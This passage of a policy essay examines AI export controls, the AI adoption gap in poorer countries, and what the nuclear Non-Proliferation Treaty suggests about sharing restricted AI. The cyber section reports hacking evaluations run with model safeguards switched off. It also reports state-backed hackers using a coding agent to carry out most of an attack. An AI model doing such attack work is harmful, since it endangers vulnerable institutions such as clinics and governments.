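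Enforcement of AI export controls has been weak. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American firms may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for more than a year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that better algorithms and a growing grey market have made restricting chips a less reliable way to control AI. But weak enforcement helps a well-funded Chinese company much more than a Ghanaian university that can't pay smugglers' prices.

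### How much poorer countries use AI

AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

People in the poorest countries still use it much less. By April 2025, on the World Bank's figures, these shares of internet users had adopted ChatGPT:

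| Country income group | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

Some of the gap reflects the use of other chatbots, especially in China. But the World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites estimates, covering several AI services, that fewer than 10% of working-age people in most of sub-Saharan Africa use AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes the gap between richer and poorer countries as widening.

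American export controls can't explain most of this gap. The figures predate the June order by more than a year, and OpenAI already offered ChatGPT in most poor countries. Lack of internet access can't be the whole explanation either, because the table counts only internet users.

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), a summary of the bank's report, estimates that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. It also estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Developing countries could thus gain almost as much and lose fewer jobs, but only if people there use AI. If exposure and adoption stay at current levels, the bank expects productivity to rise much less there than in rich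 countries.

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* compares AI to the industrial revolution, when a few countries became far richer than the rest. The World Bank's chief economist is more hopeful and calls AI a "lifeline", but the World Bank also warns that AI could widen gaps between countries if governments don't act.

A country without AI may still lose jobs to it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse development strategies based on cheap labour. For example, an American airline that buys a chatbot can cancel its contract with a call centre in the Philippines. Denying the Philippines access to the model would not save those jobs, but it would make it harder for the laid-off workers to find new work using AI.

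### Cheap tools and missing electricity

Most countries don't need to build a frontier model to benefit from AI. The World Bank reports that the biggest American AI companies expect to spend more on AI infrastructure in 2026 than Argentina's economy produces in a year. Adapting an existing model costs far less. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at about $5 each. An app called Nuru diagnoses crop diseases without an internet connection, and it recognised diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did.

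Grigorian makes a similar case from public finances in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, since many of these governments already have heavy debts. This is a good reason to doubt that restrictions on frontier models will cost poor countries much wealth in the next few years. An order like the one in June would not stop Nuru from working on a farmer's phone, but neither Nuru nor Rori would help a central bank defend itself against an attacker with Mythos.

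For many people, electricity and schooling are bigger obstacles than export rules. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet connection, while 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientists, that AI can help researchers in poorer countries write in English but they may still lack the data and computers their competitors have.

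Imported tools also need adapting, so even free access to the best model would not be enough by itself. In Nigeria, for example, a medical AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

The very poorest countries would therefore probably lose less at first from a restriction on frontier models than Brazil or India would, since Brazil and India have more of the electricity and engineers needed to use them. As poorer countries gain more of both, they would lose more from a restriction.

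### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models are the main reason to expect countries to be delayed rather than excluded, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. People usually claim that these models trail the best closed ones by months. In the two-country example, a four-month lag would cost 0.5% of income and a one-year lag would cost 1.5%.

A month-by-month comparison hides large differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models, whose safeguards they had switched off:

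| Test of hacking ability | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 known software flaws | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, though it could sometimes complete the whole attack. It could help an engineer find some flaws in a bank's software, but she would miss others that an attacker with a closed model could exploit.

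The best open models are also too large for many users to run themselves. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A country that couldn't buy or rent such chips would gain little from downloading the model. Smaller open models need much less hardware but are weaker.

Developers may also stop releasing open models. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future releases, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Existing copies would still work, but a four-month delay could then become an exclusion lasting years.

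### When restrictions protect poorer countries

Poor countries might suffer most if anybody could use the strongest models. In 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and the country declared a national emergency. The World Bank warns that old computer systems and a limited ability to detect attacks make developing countries more vulnerable to criminals with AI.

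AI also makes cyberattacks cheaper. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-backed hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that having an AI model attempt a simulated attack on a company costs about £65, though no public model completed the attack. If an attack takes a skilled team a month, criminals will choose victims rich enough to make the work worthwhile, but if it costs £65, they can profit from attacking a rural clinic that can pay a ransom of a few hundred pounds.

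Whether a restriction protects the clinic depends on who loses access. If neither criminals nor the clinic can get a powerful model, the clinic is probably safer than if both can, because it has few people able to use the model for defence. But if criminals steal a copy or use an open one, the restriction only hinders the clinic. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, restrictions can delay that spread, but the clinic benefits only if somebody repairs its software in the meantime.

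The risk of biological weapons strengthens the case for restriction. Software companies can send a fix around the world in a day, but a poor country may wait months for a new vaccine. A pathogen designed with a model's help could kill people in countries that never had access to the model, and countries with few hospitals might suffer the most.

### Guarding against the next cut-off

Governments can prepare for another order like the one in June. According to the Financial Express, the World Bank advises them to use several suppliers so that they can switch without rebuilding their systems. That would help if one company failed or raised its prices, but not if all the suppliers were American and a single order covered them all.

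Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures, including open models that a country runs on its own computers, shared regional facilities and negotiated guarantees of access. Regional facilities could make the cost manageable for small countries. Ten governments each contributing $50 million a year would have $500 million a year for chips and engineers, which is too little to compete with the leading developers but enough to run and adapt open models.

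A developer's guarantee would give customers little protection against the developer's own government. In June, Anthropic had to obey an order from the Commerce Department regardless of what it had promised its customers, most of whom had no contractual remedy. A useful guarantee would have to come from the government that could issue such an order.

Poorer countries have less to offer than Europe in exchange for such a guarantee. Röttger's plan relies on investment in data centres and on threats over trade, which the European Union can make credibly and Malawi can't. Developing countries do produce several of the minerals used in AI hardware. They can also threaten to buy from China, which the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* considers a likely response to the June order. That threat may win better terms from the United States, but a country that carried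 it out would depend on China.

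## What the nuclear bargain shows about sharing a restricted technology

Governments have already tried to confine a dangerous technology to a few countries while sharing its benefits with the rest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons and all other members agreed never to acquire any. In return, those other members were promised disarmament talks and help with civilian nuclear technology.

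### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so it qualified along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
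|---|---|---|
| II | Countries without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them |
| III | Countries without nuclear weapons | To accept inspection of all their nuclear material |
| III | All members | To supply such countries with nuclear material or special equipment only under inspection |
| IV | All members | To respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and to share the technology |
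| VI | All members | To negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. A country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, and the inspectors measure samples, seal containers and check cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so if a plant's records show 100 kilograms and the inspectors find 90, the country has to account for the missing ten. The controls on suppliers also make cheating harder, because a country that wants a secret bomb plant can't simply order the equipment.

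The treaty defines the duties of countries without nuclear weapons much more precisely than those of countries with them. The first members had to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days and bring them into force within another 18 months, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. Article IV requires members to consider the needs of developing countries but doesn't specify how much help they should get.

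### What the bargain achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

The treaty probably explains only part of this restraint. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less need for their own bombs. It also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret weapons work. Most poor countries couldn't have afforded a bomb. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly checked the sites Iraq had declared. Many countries have since agreed to broader inspections.

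Poorer members received some civilian help, but not much. The IAEA has helped them treat cancer and control insect pests, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly. Its main fund for such projects has roughly €100 million a year for about 150 countries, or less than €700,000 each on average.

Nuclear power went mostly to countries that could pay for it, whether or not they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa, which bought it from French companies while it was outside the treaty and secretly building bombs. Egypt and Bangladesh, both long-standing members, eventually ordered reactors from Russia, which lent them most of the money.

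Sharing can also undermine the restriction. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Iran has argued for years that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

Many countries call the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept inspections, and each can veto any amendment. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War weapons, but the world still has about 12,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

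The NPT still makes countries without nuclear weapons safer from one another, even if the five recognized nuclear powers never disarm. Brazil and Argentina, for example, are each safer if the other has no bomb. This is probably a better explanation than civilian nuclear help for why so many countries have stayed in the treaty.

### India's test and India's exemption

India refused to join a treaty that would have classed it permanently as a country without nuclear weapons. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. No international inspectors checked how India used the reactor.

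The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on common export rules so that a buyer refused by one country couldn't get the same equipment from another. They also became especially reluctant to sell plants that could make bomb material. In 1992 the group went further than Article III and required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those that used nothing imported. As a result, some technology became harder to buy, even for poorer countries that had kept their promises.

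In 2008, at the request of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for inspections of all nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons but agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, let inspectors into 14 of its 22 reactors, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Supporters argued that inspecting some reactors was better than inspecting hardly any, and that India badly needed electricity. Critics replied that India could now run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for bombs.

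Pakistan wanted an exemption like India's and didn't get one. Its record was worse, since one of its leading scientists had sold nuclear technology abroad, but India also offered a huge market, and the United States wanted India as a partner against China. India got imported reactors and fuel without giving up the bomb, so countries that had given it up could reasonably ask what they had gained by complying.

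### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the nuclear comparison holds because AI and nuclear technology both need something scarce. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Unlike plutonium, chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses its supply can't rely on a stockpile for long.

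The finished AI model is much harder to control. An inspector can discover a theft of plutonium because some is missing from the owner's store, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the inspector would find nothing wrong. Belfield answers that inspectors should monitor training, which requires an enormous data centre. That would help against a country training a new model, but not against one running a stolen copy, for which a few dozen chips can be enough. He also accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better methods let people train leading models with far less computing power.

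Inspectors can distinguish most reactor fuel from bomb material, because power stations usually run on uranium enriched to about 5% and bombs use about 90%. The same AI model, however, can help a hospital write letters and an army choose targets. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres pointed out that the models and chips in civilian use were already being used on the battlefield. A right to peaceful AI modelled on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would therefore be hard to grant without also allowing military use.

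Most of AI's value is also civilian. A country that gave up nuclear weapons lost no hospitals or factories, and if it went without nuclear power, it could burn coal or build dams. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose growth across its economy, so it should want much more in return than the NPT gave anyone. On the other hand, companies want to sell AI to as many people as possible, which is not true of nuclear weapons.

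Restraint by neighbours is also worth less with AI than with nuclear weapons. Brazil gains a lot if Argentina has no bomb, but Malawi gains very little if Zambia promises not to train a frontier model that it couldn't afford to train. An AI treaty would have to offer Malawi either protection from the countries that do train such models or a share of what they earn.

### Belfield's four institutions

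Belfield proposes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades, starting with national rules for the largest training runs. A developer would assess the risks and tell its government before it began training, and later it might need permission to train. Developers that refused to comply wouldn't be able to buy enough chips to train a leading model.

An International AI Agency would then make these national rules consistent. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, check that countries followed them and promote access to the technology. Belfield thinks its first members would probably be American allies and would not include China.

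Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that control the chip supply would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country could regain access by correcting its rules. The agreement would be the equivalent of the NPT's controls on suppliers. Belfield expects some of the same complaints about an unfair divide, and thinks rich importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. India's experience suggests they might also get exemptions.

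The last institution is a joint project in which the American government, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models. Earlier proposals took CERN as their example, but Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter because AI has so many military uses. Allies that put more money into the F-35 got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. The AI project's computers would be in the United States, and its members could use the finished model over the internet or through a licensed organisation in their own countries. The project might eventually buy all the newest chips, in which case other developers would have to join it or build on smaller or older models.

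Belfield ranks this project above a purely American or private one for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. Several governments would have to agree to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something the United States would largely control. He thinks allies would make secret or reckless decisions harder, because they would have to be kept informed and could withdraw. They would have less influence if they had already paid for most of the computers.

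Poorer countries get the vaguest promises in this scheme. The agency is supposed to spread the benefits of AI, but Belfield leaves open what bargaining power the Global South would have. He suggests that rich countries may want its data, or its help in preventing misuse that could spread across borders. A country that broke the rules would lose its chips, but one that failed to share would face no equivalent penalty.

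### Sharing the profits, the computers or the price

Other proposals focus on sharing. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose a company promised a fifth of its yearly profits above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing on its first $1.2 trillion of profit each year. If it made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion, or about $75 for each of the world's 800 million poorest people.

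A company risks little by making this promise because it will probably never have to pay. If it does, it will have more money and better lawyers than it has now, which it could use to contest the promise. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares instead. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but it didn't need the consent of anyone abroad.

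Shared computing would help sooner. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that groups of countries pool their computers and experts. It cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that prices its services in local currencies. A foreign company can't switch off computers that the members own, though a foreign government can still stop them from buying more.

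Lower prices for poorer countries require the least generosity from developers. If a model costs $2 a month per user to run, a developer that charges $20 in Germany can charge $3 in Malawi and still gain $1 per user, provided customers in Germany can't sign up at the Malawian price. Customers in rich countries then pay for the research. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a basic ChatGPT subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5.

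Article V of the NPT contains an early promise of this kind. Engineers once hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the treaty offered these explosions to countries without nuclear weapons at a charge that would be "as low as possible and exclude any charge for research and development". No country ever received one, largely because few people wanted harbours contaminated with radiation. A low price for AI would be more valuable than a low price for nuclear explosions, but it wouldn't help a hospital if an export order like the one in June 2026 forbade the sale.

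| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules for large training runs | Developers | Each government | Denial of chips to developers that refuse |
| International AI Agency | Member governments, if it copies the IAEA | Its members | Inspections and the chips agreement |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chipmakers, through lost sales, and countries that must comply | Mainly the exporting countries | Denial of chips to countries that don't comply |
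| Allied project | Allied governments, companies and investors | Mainly the American government | Control of the chips; allies can withdraw |
| Windfall clause | Very profitable AI companies | The company, when it signs | A court, if the contract survives |
| Shared computing | The countries that join, or donors | The members or the fund's board | Ownership of the computers |
| Lower prices | Mostly customers in rich countries | The developer | Competition, or a condition in a licence |

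### New Delhi and Geneva

Governments discussed sharing AI at two large meetings in 2026. The first was India's AI Impact Summit in February. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South. At the summit, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*.

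Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest that much about every day and a half in 2026. If a third of the fund were spent on chips, at an assumed cost of $50,000 per chip including servers and buildings, it would buy 20,000 chips. Split among 100 countries, that would be 200 chips each, enough to run about five copies of a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A few university departments and ministries could do useful work with 200 chips, but nobody could train a frontier model with them.

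The summit's declaration endorsed the idea of sharing but provided no money for it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed it. It contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. India itself did much better, with its technology minister claiming more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China*. Investors had an obvious reason to put money into a market of 1.4 billion people, but they lack that reason in most of the countries the fund was meant to help.

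In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked building countries' own abilities first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

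According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the two co-chairs recorded agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, and that this requires sustained investment. They did not announce who would provide the money. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had asked for financing and measurable progress.

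Guterres's other requests had made a little more progress. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share AI training and expertise. He told the meeting that he would soon send his recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. But he is stepping down after ten years, as *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out. His successor will have to argue for the fund. Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

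Chatham House expects the UN talks to be most useful for modest technical work, such as common definitions and ways of reporting incidents, because the talks can't bind the United States or China. Common rules would let a developer in Kenya test its product once instead of once for every market, but they wouldn't give Kenya any chips.

### When the holders no longer need consent

The main objection to all these bargains is that a country may break its promise to share once the reason for making it is gone. Suppose sharing AI costs the United States $10 billion a year and the cooperation it gets in return is worth $30 billion, so it keeps its promise. If it later learns to make all its own chips and the cooperation is worth only $4 billion, it can gain a net $6 billion a year by breaking the promise.

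Members of the NPT gave up some of their bargaining power in 1995. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which they could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. Fixed periods would have let them demand progress on disarmament before each renewal. They chose to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for new promises, including a ban on all nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty the next year, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect.

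Some American allies now have bargaining power over AI. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to start their own project if the United States excluded them, though he doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. Poorer countries have much less to withhold, and anyone who built an AI that could do most human work might need even less from them.

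They can partly protect themselves by asking for compensation early. A country that expects the holders to lose interest in the bargain after three years should prefer $4 billion now to $1 billion a year for ten years. Chips soon go out of date, which makes withholding them an effective punishment but also makes them a poor form of early compensation. An open-weight model lasts longer because nobody can take it back, but publishing the most dangerous models would end the restriction that the bargain was supposed to protect. Power stations, trained engineers and money in a fund that the holders don't control would keep their value better without spreading the dangerous technology.

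The threat to buy from a rival may protect poorer countries for longer than any contract. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Both countries are looking for partners. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. By then, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization.

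The threat would be much weaker if the United States and China agreed to restrict AI together, and such an agreement might well make the world safer. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons when they wrote much of the NPT together in the middle of the Cold War.
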